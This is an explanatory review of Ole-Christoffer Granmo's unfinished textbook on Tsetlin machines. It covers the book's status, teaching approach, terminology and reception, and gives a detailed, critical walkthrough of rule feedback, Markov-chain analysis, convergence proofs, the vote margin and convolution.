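# Ole-Christoffer Granmo's "An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines"

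## What is the book, how much of it exists, and who uses it?

*An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines* is a free online textbook by Ole-Christoffer Granmo, a computer scientist at the University of Agder in Norway. It teaches the Tsetlin machine, a machine learning method that Granmo introduced in 2018. The method learns "if ... then" rules from examples and classifies new cases by a vote among those rules. Granmo has been releasing the book a chapter at a time since 2021 and has not finished it. He writes mainly for undergraduates and offers the method as an open alternative to what he calls the black boxes of Big Tech.

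According to *About the author*, a page on the book's website, Granmo discovered programming at ten and took his master's degree (1999) and doctorate (2004) at the University of Oslo. He is the founding director of the University of Agder's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR). Much of his research concerns learning automata, very simple devices that learn by trial and error, and the Tsetlin machine grew out of that field. In 2022 the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Consortium (NORA) gave his work on the machine its prize for AI research paper of the decade. Granmo co-founded NORA, so the prize is weaker evidence of the method's standing than one from an independent body would be.

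### The machine in one small example

Take a class called Car and a feature called Four Wheels, both from Granmo's early chapters, and add two invented features, Wings and Carries Passengers. A feature is a statement that is either true or false of the object in question. Each feature also has a negation (not Four Wheels, not Wings, not Carries Passengers), so three features give six building blocks. The name for these building blocks is literals. A rule joins some of them with "and", and it votes for a class whenever all of them are true. A trained machine might end up with these rules:

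- if Four Wheels and not Wings then Car
- if Carries Passengers and not Wings then Car
- if Wings then Plane

A family car makes the two Car rules true and the Plane rule false, so Car wins by two votes to none. A lorry that carries only freight gets one vote for Car, which is enough to win. A motorcycle also gets one vote for Car, because it carries passengers and has no wings. This classification is wrong, but anyone who reads the rules can see why it happened. With enough motorcycles among the training examples, the faulty rule would probably have included Four Wheels as well.

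Finding good rules is the hard part. Each of the six literals can be in a rule or out of it, so even this example has 2^6 = 64 possible rules. The 4×4-pixel black-and-white images in Chapter 4 have 32 literals, which give more than four billion possible rules. Realistic problems have far too many possible rules to try them all.

Granmo gives every literal in every rule its own minimal learner, a Tsetlin automaton, whose entire memory is one integer. In his first chapter, the integer runs from 1 to 10. From 1 to 5 the literal is "forgotten" and left out of the rule, and from 6 to 10 it is "memorized" and included. During training the integer goes up or down one step at a time, depending on whether the rule and the literal were true of the latest example and whether the example belonged to the rule's class.

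The vote depends only on which half of the range a literal is in. Its exact position determines how many steps it takes to reverse the decision. A literal at 6 drops out after one step down, while a literal at 10 needs five. A longer range therefore makes the rule less sensitive to a few unusual examples.

This device is much older than the Tsetlin machine. Michael Tsetlin, a Soviet mathematician and physicist who worked on cybernetics and died in 1966 at the age of 41, described it in a 1961 paper on how finite automata behave in a random environment. Lecture slides by Yakovlev (2023) call it a mathematical "rat brain" and show it beside a T-maze, where a rat must turn left or right at a junction. If one half of the counter's range stands for left and the other for right, a reward pushes the counter deeper into the half that produced the choice. A penalty pushes it back towards the middle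 and, if penalties continue, into the other half. The device can learn which way to turn without a map of the maze, even if an arm gives a reward only some of the time.

In 2018, Granmo added a way to make large numbers of these automata build rules together. A machine needs two automata per feature per rule. In *torchtsetlin*, Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026) tested a machine with 2,000 rules for each of the ten handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so each rule needs 1,568 automata and the whole machine has about 31 million. At one byte each, they take up about 30 megabytes.

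### Three chapters and a gap

The earliest dated part of the book is its code, which comes as notebooks (documents that combine text with runnable Python code). Their citation file, reproduced in the *tsetlinmachinebook* entry of Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of scientific software, gives the release date as 11 September 2021 and the version as 0.0.0. Chapter 2, on classification, is dated 13 November 2022 and runs from page 37 to page 69. A footnote in it announces a replacement for the first version of Chapter 1, so that version was out by then. Chapter 4, on convolution, a technique for scanning an image through a small window, is dated 9 December 2023 and runs from page 73 to page 88.

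Chapter 3 is supposed to cover regression, the prediction of a number instead of a class. The page numbering leaves three pages for it, and in August 2026 the website's table of contents still listed it as "coming soon". Readers can download only Chapters 1, 2 and 4, which total fewer than ninety pages. The later chapters, such as "Pattern Weighing and Sharing", "Auto-Encoding" and "Graphs", appear to exist only as titles.

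The book is unfinished, well past Granmo's target date. In a Reddit thread on 17 November 2023, Granmo linked to the book, and a reader asked about its chapter on time series. He replied that the convolution chapter would come in a few weeks and regression after that, and that he aimed to complete the book within six months. The convolution chapter appeared 22 days later. It is the latest chapter with a known date and is now three years old.

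Meanwhile, the plan for the book has changed. In Chapter 4 (2023), Granmo says that time series will return in Chapter 10, but Chapter 10 in the current table of contents is "Natural Language and Image Processing". An older description of the contents, on the website of the British start-up Literal Labs, includes chapters on confidence measures and composite models. The current list has chapters on hierarchical representation and graphs, and graphs are the subject of *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (2025), a research paper by Granmo and fourteen co-authors. The plan seems to follow the research, which keeps the book current but also keeps changing what Granmo has to cover. That may be part of the reason why regression, a much older variant of the machine, has yet to be covered.

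### How Granmo teaches

The book presents intuition before mathematics. Chapter 1 takes the reader through a working classifier. Judging by the cross-references in Chapter 4, the sections of Chapter 1 cover, in order, evaluating a rule, updating it on examples of its own class, updating it on examples of other classes, and getting several rules to cooperate. Chapter 2 analyzes mathematically what the machine learns. Granmo opens it by calling the whole chapter optional, and it includes a further optional passage for readers who want to solve the equations exactly instead of approximating the answer by repeated matrix multiplication.

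Granmo suggests that readers who want to skip the mathematics go straight to Chapter 3, but that chapter does not exist. They can go to Chapter 4 instead without losing much, since it builds almost entirely on Chapter 1.

Granmo addresses the reader as "you" and introduces each abstract tool with a familiar example. He models the weather before he models learning as a random process. A sunny day follows a sunny day with probability 0.8 and a rainy day with probability 0.7, and he calculates that 78% of days are sunny in the long run. He explains the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of two people who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off, before he treats literals as players in a game. His image-recognition problem uses four pictures of a circle and four of a cross, each small enough to draw on squared paper. He writes procedures as numbered steps that a student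 could program line by line, and he ends each chapter with a list of main points.

The exercises are few and vary a lot in difficulty. In Chapter 4, Granmo writes out a rule for each of four circles and leaves the rules for the four crosses as an exercise, which takes a few minutes. In Chapter 2, he asks the reader to construct the random process for two rules with two literals each. That process has 256 states (Granmo mistakenly writes "transitions") and would be tedious to construct by hand. Neither chapter includes solutions.

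The notebooks were last changed more than four years ago, according to their catalogue entry at Ecosyste.ms, so they are older than the convolution chapter. For newer variants, Granmo referred the Reddit readers to tmu, a general software library from his research centre that includes convolution. But tmu is a research tool, and a beginner will find it harder to follow than a notebook written to go with a chapter.

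### Two vocabularies

A student who moves on from the book to the research literature has to learn a second set of terms. Researchers call the updates that a rule receives during training Type I and Type II feedback, and Granmo originally did too. In a footnote in Chapter 2, he says he renamed them Recognize, Erase and Reject Feedback because these names are easier to remember. The new names are also more exact, since Type I covers two quite different updates. Several other terms differ as well.

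| In the book | In research papers | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Clause | Literals joined by "and"; votes when all are true |
| Literal Automaton | Tsetlin automaton | The counter for one literal in one rule |
| Memorized, Forgotten | Include, exclude | Upper and lower half of the counter's range |
| Recognize Feedback | Type Ia | Update when the rule is true of an example of its own class |
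| Erase Feedback | Type Ib | Update when the rule is false of an example of its own class |
| Reject Feedback | Type II | Update when the rule is true of an example of another class |
| Forget Value, 1/s | Specificity, s | Probability of moving a literal one step towards being forgotten |
| Vote Margin, T | Threshold or margin, T | Vote sum at which rules stop receiving feedback |

The new names have seen modest use. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (Shende, Helin and colleagues, 2026), which Granmo co-wrote, uses them alongside the old ones. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* and *torchtsetlin*, which he also co-wrote, use only the old names, Type I and Type II. Since Granmo's own group still uses the old names, the table will stay useful for a while.

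### Is it the field's reference text?

Literal Labs, which develops logic-based AI, recommends the book as a comprehensive free resource and "a pivotal tool" for anyone moving away from black-box models. The company has an interest in promoting the book, because it presents the Tsetlin machine as the breakthrough behind its own technology. It also treats the planned chapters on language, images and time series as though they were already available.

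Citations are a better test, and they go more often to the 2018 paper in which Granmo introduced the machine than to the book. *torchtsetlin*, a November 2026 paper by Thambawita and colleagues, including Granmo, has 33 references, and the book is not among them. It cites the 2018 paper for the machine, and Tsetlin's 1961 article and Narendra and Thathachar's 1989 textbook *Learning Automata* for the automaton. It also cites four software libraries that Granmo wrote or co-wrote, so its references are not limited to journal articles.

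Shende and colleagues use the names Recognize, Erase and Reject and refer readers to the 2018 paper for a detailed explanation of each, but Granmo adopted those names only later, for the book. *Autonomous Collaborative Learning Among an Ensemble of Tsetlin Machines with Consensus-Based Inference* (2026) also cites the 2018 paper.

Researchers normally cite the first publication of an idea, so a textbook can teach many people without being cited. But there is just as little evidence that the book is used in teaching. No known public syllabus assigns it, though lecturers may use it without saying so online.

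Another rough measure is the number of GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark code. In October 2025, CAIR's GitHub page showed 46 stars for the book's notebooks and 488 for the main Tsetlin machine code. The tmu library had 158. Stars don't measure chapter downloads, and many students read a textbook without using its code. Still, the gap would probably be smaller than ten to one if most newcomers to the field were working through the book with its notebooks. The 2018 paper is more plausibly the field's reference text, and the book is better described as an introduction for beginners.

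The book reaches some people outside Granmo's circle. In *Interpretable rule-based learning in an autonomous thermodynamic network*, Suderman and Rubino (2026) designed a Tsetlin machine in which simulated heat-driven logic gates evaluate the rules. They work in the physics laboratory at the University of Bristol, and they cite the book ahead of the 2018 paper. Their explanation of the machine seems to follow the book closely. It describes features and literals, uses "rules" where most papers use "clauses", gives each literal ten memory positions, and works through an example about telling cats from birds.

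They also wrongly credit Tsetlin himself with introducing the machine in the 1960s, citing Granmo's book for the claim. And they say Type II feedback weakens the literals that were true of the wrongly matched example, but Granmo's scheme leaves those literals unchanged and adjusts only the false ones.

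## How does the book explain the learning of a single rule?

Chapter 1 introduces three kinds of feedback that move the literals' counters and so determine which literals make up a rule. Chapter 2, *Classification* (Granmo, 2022), restates them and works out their long-run effects. Chapter 4, *Convolution* (Granmo, 2023), presents them as steps of a complete algorithm.

### Three kinds of feedback

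The kind of feedback depends on whether the example belongs to the rule's class and whether the rule is true of it.

| Example belongs to | Rule is | Feedback | Literals true of the example | Literals false of the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule's class | True | Recognize | Up, with probability 1 | Down, with probability 1/s |
| The rule's class | False | Erase | Down, with probability 1/s | Down, with probability 1/s |
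| Another class | True | Reject | No change | Up, with probability 1 |
| Another class | False | None | No change | No change |

The programmer chooses s, which is at least 1. With s = 4, a literal due to go down has a one in four chance of doing so, and each literal gets its own random draw. Another draw, which depends on the Vote Margin, determines whether the rule receives any feedback on a given example.

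Suppose a rule from the Car example has Four Wheels at position 7 out of 10, and Carries Passengers and not Wings both at 5. Only Four Wheels is in the upper half, so the rule is "if Four Wheels then Car". When a family car arrives, the rule is true of it, which triggers Recognize Feedback. Four Wheels goes up to 8, and the other two go up to 6 and join the rule, which becomes "if Four Wheels and Carries Passengers and not Wings then Car".

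The next example is a lorry that carries only freight. It belongs to the class Car, but the rule is false for it, so Erase Feedback follows. The literal Carries Passengers caused the mismatch, and with probability 1/s it drops to 5 and leaves the rule. The literal not Wings has the same chance of leaving, because Erase Feedback ignores whether a literal was true of the example. Erase Feedback can therefore remove useful literals, which later examples have to restore.

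Suppose both literals leave the rule, which goes back to "if Four Wheels then Car". A passenger plane with four wheels then makes the rule true and triggers Reject Feedback. This raises the literals that are false of the plane, so not Wings returns to 6 and the rule no longer matches planes. Not Four Wheels also goes up, because it is false of the plane. If it joined Four Wheels in the rule, the rule would contradict itself and match nothing until Erase Feedback removed one of the two. Reject Feedback raises every literal that could block the mistake by the same amount, and examples of the rule's own class are needed to lower the bad candidates again.

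Granmo (2018), in *The Tsetlin Machine*, described the same movements as rewards and penalties for including or excluding a literal. The two accounts differ in one probability. When a rule correctly matches an example, the 2018 scheme moves the rule's true literals up with probability (s − 1)/s. The book calls this probability the Memorize Value, and Chapter 2 fixes it at 1.0. The 2018 scheme also allows 1.0 as an option called boosting, which Granmo recommended because it improved accuracy on some real data sets.

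The fixed value makes the arithmetic easier, but it also changes the effect of small values of s. At s = 1 the original probability is zero, so a correct match would never move a literal up. Several of the chapter's examples use s = 1 and depend on the fixed value.

### From the weather to a literal

Chapter 2 uses a Markov chain to work out where a literal ends up if training goes on indefinitely. A Markov chain is a random process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one. In the book's weather example, the chance that rain follows a sunny day is 0.2, and the chance that sun follows a rainy day is 0.7. Over a long period, the weather must turn from sun to rain as often as it turns back, so 0.2 times the share of sunny days equals 0.7 times the share of rainy days. Sunny days therefore outnumber rainy ones by seven to two, which gives shares of 0.78 and 0.22.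 These shares are the chain's stationary distribution, and they don't depend on the weather on the first day.

A literal's counter is also a Markov chain, with its positions as the states. Granmo uses a memory of four positions, where 1 and 2 leave the literal L out of the rule and 3 and 4 put it in. The rule is for a class Y and can contain only L. When L is out, the rule is empty, and an empty rule counts as true during training. An example can then affect the counter in three ways:

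- If L is true and the class is Y, the counter goes up.
- If L is false and the class is Y, the counter goes down with probability 1/s.
- If L is false and the class is not Y, the counter goes up, but only from positions 1 and 2.

If L is true and the class is not Y, nothing happens.

P(L|Y) is the share of class Y examples in which L is true, and q is the share in which it is false. The probability of a step up from position 1 or 2 is a = P(L|Y)P(Y) + P(not-L|not-Y)P(not-Y). From position 3, it is only P(L|Y)P(Y). The probability of a step down from any position above 1 is qP(Y)/s.

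As with the weather, steps up between two neighbouring positions must be as frequent in the long run as steps down. Position 2 is therefore sa/(qP(Y)) times as likely as position 1, and position 3 is more likely than position 2 by the same factor. Position 4 is sP(L|Y)/q times as likely as position 3. Multiplying these ratios out gives the book's formula, in which the four probabilities are proportional to:

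- Position 1: q^3 P(Y)^2
- Position 2: q^2 s a P(Y)
- Position 3: q s^2 a^2
- Position 4: P(L|Y) s^3 a^2

The powers of s show the effect of the Forget Value. Position 1 has no factor of s and position 4 has three, so a larger s moves the literal towards the top of the range.

### A literal can be in a rule without being informative

Granmo applies the formula to a class that makes up 90% of the examples and a literal that is true of 10% of them. Here q is 0.9 and a is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The literal spends its time as follows:

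| Position | s = 1 | s = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (out of the rule) | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 2 (out of the rule) | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 3 (in the rule) | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 4 (in the rule) | 0.004 | 0.55 |
| In the rule, total | 0.04 | 0.87 |

At s = 1, a step down from position 3 has probability 0.81 and a step up has probability 0.09, so the literal rarely stays in the rule. At s = 15, the probability of a step down falls to 0.054, and the same rare literal is in the rule 87% of the time.

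Yet this literal carries no information about the class. It is true of 10% of the examples of Y and 10% of the others, so Y's share of the examples where it is true is 90%, the same as its share overall. Granmo points this out at s = 1, where the machine mostly leaves the literal out. He then raises s to show that slower forgetting retains rarer patterns, but doesn't mention that the pattern retained here is useless for telling the classes apart.

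The chapter contrasts this with a literal that does discriminate. The literal is true for 99% of the examples in class Y and half of the others. Y makes up 82% of the data, and s is again 15. The rule includes the literal with probability 0.9999, which Granmo presents as evidence that Tsetlin machines prioritize discriminating patterns.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the new literal is also about ten times as common in class Y as the old one, and its frequency alone is enough to explain the result. The same formula gives more than 0.9999 even for a literal that is useless because it is true of 99% of both classes.

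Discrimination matters in the formula, but less than frequency. With two equally common classes and s = 1, a literal that is true of half the examples of Y is in the rule 80% of the time if it is true of only 10% of the other examples. If it is true of half the other examples, it is uninformative, but it is in the rule 73% of the time. If it is true of 90% of them, it is evidence against Y, but it is still in the rule 57% of the time.

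Reject Feedback can help add a literal to a rule because the literal is false for other classes. But only examples of the rule's own class can push a literal out, so feedback never pushes one out because it is true for other classes.

Adding memory positions does not solve this problem, because it strengthens whatever tendency the feedback already has, right or wrong. When Granmo gives the discriminating literal eight positions instead of four, its probability of being in the rule becomes almost exactly 1, and he concludes that more positions improve learning accuracy exponentially. But with eight positions, the uninformative literal from the table would also be in the rule more often at s = 15, 96% of the time instead of 87%. At s = 1, its share would fall from 4% to 0.2%.

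The same thing happens in full-sized machines, not just in a model with one literal. In *Learning Minimalistic Tsetlin Machine Clauses with Markov Boundary-Guided Pruning*, Granmo, Andersen and colleagues (2023) proposed an additional kind of feedback to remove superfluous literals. It gives each literal a second counter and alternates between cases where the whole rule is true and cases where the rest of the rule is true and the literal is ignored. If the rule's class is equally common in both, the literal adds nothing. The second counter's movements then cancel out on average, and an occasional extra step down eventually removes the literal.

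On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this feedback reduced the average rule from about 40 literals to fewer than five, while accuracy held steady. The machine therefore didn't need most of the literals that ordinary feedback had put into its rules.

Zhang, Jiao and Granmo (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions*, found one reason why irrelevant literals may not reduce accuracy. When a machine has more rules than it needs, some can include an irrelevant literal while others include its negation. Both groups vote for the same class, so the irrelevant feature has no effect on the result. When rules are scarce, irrelevant literals tend to drop out.

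### Two literals as players in a game

With two literals, what happens to each depends on where the other is, so the book turns to game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two partners in crime in separate cells, and neither can consult the other. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If both betray each other, each gets five. If only one betrays the other, the traitor goes free and the partner gets twenty. Granmo treats literals as players in the same situation, each "choosing" whether to be in the rule without communicating with the rest.

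The book uses a separate game for each kind of example, so two literals and two possible classes give eight games. In one of them, the example belongs to class Y, Literal One is false and Literal Two is true. If Literal One is in the rule and Literal Two is out, the rule is "if Literal One then Y", which is false of this example. Erase Feedback follows, and each literal moves down with probability 1/s. Literal Two can therefore move down even though it is true of the example, because Literal One is in the rule. If both literals were out, the empty rule would count as true, and Recognize Feedback would move Literal Two up.

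The analogy with the prisoner's dilemma is limited. A prisoner does better by betraying no matter what the partner does, which traps both in a bad outcome, but no single choice is always best for a literal. Granmo designed the feedback in 2018 so that the stable combinations of choices would be accurate rules.

To find the long-run result, Granmo combines the eight games into one Markov chain whose states are pairs of positions. Two literals with four positions each give 16 states. Each literal's move down depends on a separate random draw, so the probabilities multiply. In the simplest version, with two positions per literal, a rule that contains both literals and fails to match an example of its class loses both at once with probability 1/s^2. This probability is 1/16 when s = 4 and 1 when s = 1.

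In the most useful example, two literals have four equally common combinations of truth values. When both literals are true, 99% of examples belong to class Y. When only one is true, 90% do, and when neither is true, 10% do. Each literal has eight positions.

According to Granmo's table of results, at s = 1 the rule contains only Literal One a little over 40% of the time and only Literal Two equally often. At s = 4, it contains both literals about 95% of the time, and the rule "if Literal One and Literal Two then Y" is right in 99% of the cases it matches.

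The change follows from the feedback. When a rule matches an example of its class, all its literals go up, and when it fails to match one, each goes down with probability 1/s. These movements balance if the rule matches 1/(s + 1) of the class, which is one half at s = 1 and one fifth at s = 4. A rule with either literal alone matches 65% of class Y, which is enough at both settings. A rule with both literals matches 34%, which is enough only at s = 4.

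Granmo gives the cut-off as 1/s, which is correct for the 2018 probabilities but not for a Memorize Value of 1.0. The difference hardly matters at s = 15, but at s = 1 a cut-off of 1/s would exclude every pattern that is not true of the whole class.

"If Literal One then Y" is right in 94.5% of the cases it matches. Adding Literal Two raises this to 99% but almost halves the share of class Y that the rule matches. A machine with a larger s therefore needs other rules to cover the remaining examples.

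### A distribution over rules

In another scenario, Granmo makes Literal One less informative and keeps s at 1. When only Literal One is true, 70% of examples now belong to Y, compared with 90% when only Literal Two is true. He describes the result as the machine picking the best literal, but the rule consists of Literal Two alone only about two thirds of the time. It contains only the weaker Literal One roughly a sixth of the time, and both literals most of the remaining time.

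This illustrates the chapter's main conclusion, that learning leads to a probability distribution over rules rather than to one fixed rule. The distribution depends on the data, the memory depth, the Forget Value and the Memorize Value, but not on where the counters started. The rule in place when training stops is one draw from this distribution. In the scenario with two equally good literals, stopping a little later could give the other rule with the same data. More positions per literal would make such switches rarer.

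Granmo calculates all this for at most two literals per rule, because each added literal multiplies the number of states. A rule for the handwritten digits has 1,568 literals, which at four positions each would give 4^1,568 states. The book therefore extrapolates its account of larger rules from very small ones.

Granmo also writes that the Tsetlin machine "never stands still", which is too general. If a literal is true of every example of class Y, then q is zero and nothing can move the literal's counter down, so it rises to the top position and stays there. Zhang and colleagues proved that whole machines can settle permanently on the correct rules when the training data contain no errors. They also proved that the movement never stops when some examples are wrongly labelled, as is common in real data.

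## How do many rules vote and recognize patterns in images?

A single rule drifts towards one frequent pattern. If a class has several patterns, the machine needs several rules and some way to stop them all from learning the same pattern. The book's solution is the Vote Margin, written T. Chapter 2 ends with a very small problem that shows why T matters.

### Two rules and one "or"

An example belongs to class Y if x1 or x2 is true, or both are. Each feature is independently true half the time, and one label in ten is wrong. The machine has two rules for Y, each with four memory positions per literal. The rules can use only the literals x1 and x2, so one has to become "if x1 then Y" and the other "if x2 then Y". If the rules could also use negated literals, there would be other solutions, such as "if x1" together with "if not x1 and x2".

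Granmo first lets the two rules learn without coordination. In the most likely state (probability 0.31), all four counters are at the top and both rules are "if x1 and x2 then Y". Judging by the entries in his table, both rules have this form roughly two thirds of the time. When they do, the machine misses every example in which only one feature is true. This happens because each rule's feedback doesn't depend on the other rule, and "x1 and x2" matches 32% of class Y, which is often enough for a rule to keep both literals.

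He then adds a Vote Margin of 2. The chance that a rule gets feedback now depends on how many of the two rules are true of the example:

| Votes for Y | Chance of feedback, example labelled Y | Chance of feedback, example labelled not Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both rules are "x1 and x2". An example of Y with both features true gets two votes, so it triggers no feedback and no longer strengthens the two literals. An example of Y with only x1 true gets no votes, so both rules receive Erase Feedback and may lose literals. Once one rule contains only x1 and the other only x2, every example with one true feature gets one vote and strengthens the matching rule half the time. The new distribution has two peaks of 0.16, one for each way of assigning x1 and x2 to the two rules.

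### Probabilities that round to zero

Granmo writes that any solution involving "x1 and x2" now "occurs with zero probability". His table can't show this, because it gives only two decimals. Its 22 non-zero entries are all for correct pairs of rules and add up to 0.76. Ordinary rounding could have removed at most 0.11 from those entries, and at most 0.05 from the ten other states that represent correct pairs. Wrong pairs must therefore occur at least 8% of the time.

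Some of these wrong pairs contain an empty rule or two copies of the same rule. But 112 of the 256 states contain "x1 and x2" at least once, and any of them could have a probability just below 0.005 and appear as zero.

Wrong labels alone can produce the bad rule. Suppose we have the correct pair and an example in which only x1 is true but the label is not Y, as happens in 2.5% of the data. The condition of the rule "if x1 then Y" holds in this example, so half the time the rule receives Reject Feedback, which raises x2's position. If x2 starts at position 1, two such steps add it to the rule.

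The chance of a step up is 0.0125 per example, and the chance of a step down is 0.25/s. Granmo doesn't give the value of s here, but the ratio between each peak and its neighbours (0.16 to 0.04) fits an s of about 5. With that value, steps down are four times as likely as steps up, so the bad rule is uncommon but possible.

The rule "x1 and x2" can appear even when every label is correct. Erase Feedback sometimes removes every literal from a rule, and an empty rule counts as true. If the literals x1 and x2 are then both at position 2, an example of the other class with both features false moves them up together, and both enter the rule.

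### What the convergence proofs cover

Granmo and his colleagues have published several proofs that a Tsetlin machine converges "almost surely", which means that with unlimited training it has probability 1 of reaching a correct state that it never leaves. Except where noted below, the proofs assume that every label is correct and that every combination of features keeps appearing.

*On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the IDENTITY- and NOT Operators* (2020) covers the simplest case, one rule and one feature. In *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) moved on to exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is true. They began with two rules, each with four literals and two positions per literal. With s = 10 and T = 1, they multiplied the Markov chain's transition matrix by itself until it stopped changing.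 All the probability ended up in two states, the correct pair of rules in either order. They then proved convergence for larger machines, provided T is at most half the number of rules.

The proof also shows how the Vote Margin, T, lets learning settle. If both patterns always trigger feedback, examples of "x2 and not x1" keep removing literals from a rule that has learned "x1 and not x2", so no state is permanent. When T rules match one pattern, its examples stop triggering feedback, and the machine learns only from the other pattern. Some rules may then switch to that pattern, and examples of the first trigger feedback again. The process ends when both patterns have T rules at the same time, which requires at least 2T rules.

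For "or", 2T rules are enough, rather than T for each of its three patterns (only x1, only x2, and both), because "if x1" covers two patterns at once. Jiao, Zhang and Granmo proved in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the AND and the OR Operators* (2021) that learning stops once every pattern has at least T votes and no rule is true when both features are false. "And" is easier because it has only one pattern, so a rule converges to "x1 and x2" even if the Vote Margin never blocks feedback.

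When the Vote Margin T is more than half the number of rules, rules learning "or" never settle permanently. The book's example has two rules and T = 2, so its rules would keep changing even if all the labels were correct. With T = 1 and correct labels, the two rules could settle permanently on the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this limit with seven rules. At T = 3, the updates stopped after a few passes through the data. At T = 4, they continued. Each pattern kept at least two rules in the run shown, but in some other runs one pattern had only a single rule.

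The same paper explains why wrong labels keep the counters moving at any T. When T rules match a pattern, its correctly labelled examples no longer trigger feedback. But when a mislabelled example of the pattern arrives, their votes make Reject Feedback certain, and this feedback can add an unwanted literal to a finished rule. The bad rule in the book's example arises this way, which is another reason to doubt the "zero probability".

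In practice, wrong labels may do little harm. When Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the "or" class's examples, each pattern still had at least two of the seven rules. The counters never stopped moving, but with T = 4 they would have kept moving even with correct labels. In a harder test, a machine with 20 rules learned XOR in 99% of 200 runs, even though 40% of the labels were wrong and ten irrelevant features accompanied the two that mattered.

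Zhang and colleagues also extend the results to any number of features. With m rules, T must be at most m/e, rounded down, where e is the number of clusters. They define a cluster as a group of patterns that share at least one true feature, because they assume one rule can cover the whole group, as "if x1" does for two of the "or" patterns.

As worded, this condition allows values of T that are too large. Suppose a class requires x1 and exactly one of x2 and x3. Its two patterns share x1, so they form one cluster, and the condition allows T to be as large as m. But x1 is the only literal true of both patterns, and the rule "if x1" also matches examples of the other class, such as those where all three features are true. Each pattern therefore needs its own T rules, so T can be at most half of m.

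People rarely know how many patterns a class contains in real data, so they usually have to find a good T by trial and error.

### The full learning algorithm

Chapter 2's machine has rules for only one class. In Chapter 4, Granmo gives the general algorithm, in which both classes have rules and T can be any positive whole number. For each training example, the machine does the following:

1. It evaluates every rule.
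2. It counts the votes for the example's own class, subtracts the votes for the other class, and calls the result v.
3. If v is above T, it sets v to T. If v is below −T, it sets v to −T.
4. It selects each rule for feedback with probability (T − v)/(2T), using a separate random draw for each rule.
5. It gives each selected rule Recognize, Erase, Reject or no feedback, depending on the rule's class and whether the rule is true.

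Suppose T = 10 and the image shows a circle. Early in training, two Circle rules and eight Cross rules might be true of the image, so v is −6 and each rule has a 16/20 = 0.8 chance of feedback. Later, seven Circle rules and three Cross rules might be true, so v is 4 and the chance falls to 0.3. If 12 Circle rules and one Cross rule are true, v is 11, which step 3 reduces to 10, and no rule gets feedback. Without step 3, the formula would give a probability of −0.05.

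A larger T makes more rules work together on each example, because feedback continues until the winning side leads by T votes. Each pattern then needs more rules, so the machine must be larger.

The general formula doesn't reproduce Chapter 2's schedule. If T = 2 and only Y has rules, an example of Y triggers feedback with probability 0.5, 0.25 or 0 for zero, one or two votes, which is half of Chapter 2's values. For an example of the other class, one vote gives 0.75 instead of 0.5, and two votes give 1 in both schedules. The formula therefore does more than slow learning down, as halving every probability would.

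Reject Feedback therefore becomes stronger relative to the other two kinds. In the "or" problem, the ratio of steps up to steps down for the unwanted x2 triples. The figures in Chapter 2 therefore don't quite match the algorithm in Chapter 4, and Granmo doesn't comment on the difference. In a full machine, rules for the other class would reduce the effect, because their votes also count towards v and can stop feedback.

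### Scanning an image with rules

Chapter 4 applies this algorithm to patterns that can appear in different places. One example is an electrocardiogram, where a waveform that indicates heart disease might occur at any point in the recording. The machine has to find the waveform to learn its shape, but finding it requires having already learned the shape.

The worked example uses the 4×4 images of circles and crosses. A circle is four black pixels around a white one, and a cross is the same shape with a black centre. Each shape appears once in each corner, so a machine that uses all 16 pixels as features needs eight rules, one for each shape in each corner.

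Convolution reduces the eight rules to two. The machine looks at the image through a 3×3 window, which has four possible positions, and numbers the nine pixels by their place in the window instead of their place in the image. X1,2 is then always the middle pixel of the window's top row. A single rule describes a circle in any corner:

- if X1,2 and X2,1 and X2,3 and X3,2 and not X2,2 then Circle

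The rule for a cross is the same, except that it has X2,2 instead of not X2,2. A larger image adds window positions but needs no new rules.

Granmo tests the circle rule on an image with a circle in the lower left corner. In the table below, T stands for a black pixel and F for a white one. The window's position is written as column, then row, both counted from zero.

| Window position | Pixels, row by row | Literals that fail | Rule |
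| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | FFF, FTF, TFT | All five | False |
| (1, 0) | FFF, TFF, FTF | X1,2 and X2,3 | False |
| (0, 1) | FTF, TFT, FTF | None | True |
| (1, 1) | TFF, FTF, TFF | All five | False |

The machine joins the four results with "or". One patch matches, so the rule is true of the image and casts one vote for Circle. It would still cast only one vote if several patches matched, so a single rule can detect a shape but can't count how often it occurs. It also can't require a shape to be absent from the whole image, because "not" applies only to pixels within a patch.

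During training, Recognize and Reject Feedback depend on which literals are true, and this differs between patches. The machine therefore picks one of the matching patches at random and uses its pixels for the update. Erase Feedback lowers literals whether or not they are true, so it doesn't need a patch.

The random choice of patch can update a rule wrongly at first. For example, the half-trained rule "if X2,1 and not X2,2 then Circle" matches two patches of the test image, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the machine picks (0, 1), which contains the whole circle, all the missing literals go up. If it picks (1, 0), which contains only part of the circle, X3,2 goes up but X1,2 and X2,3 may go down. As the rule gains the right literals, it stops matching partial circles, so more of its updates come from whole ones. The machine can therefore learn where the shape is and what it looks like at the same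 time.

The trained rule would probably be longer than the one in the book. The four corner pixels are white in every patch that contains a whole circle, so Recognize Feedback would also raise their negations, even though the corners are also white around a cross.

### Where in the image a pattern counts

Ignoring position is sometimes a mistake. Granmo's example is a handwritten 7, whose top stroke resembles the bottom of a 2. A rule for the stroke is more precise if it applies only to the upper part of the image.

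To make this possible, he adds the window's position to the features with thermometer encoding. Three features represent a number from 0 to 3. X1 is true if the number is at least 1, X2 if it is at least 2, and X3 if it is at least 3. The condition "X1 and not X3" means the number is 1 or 2.

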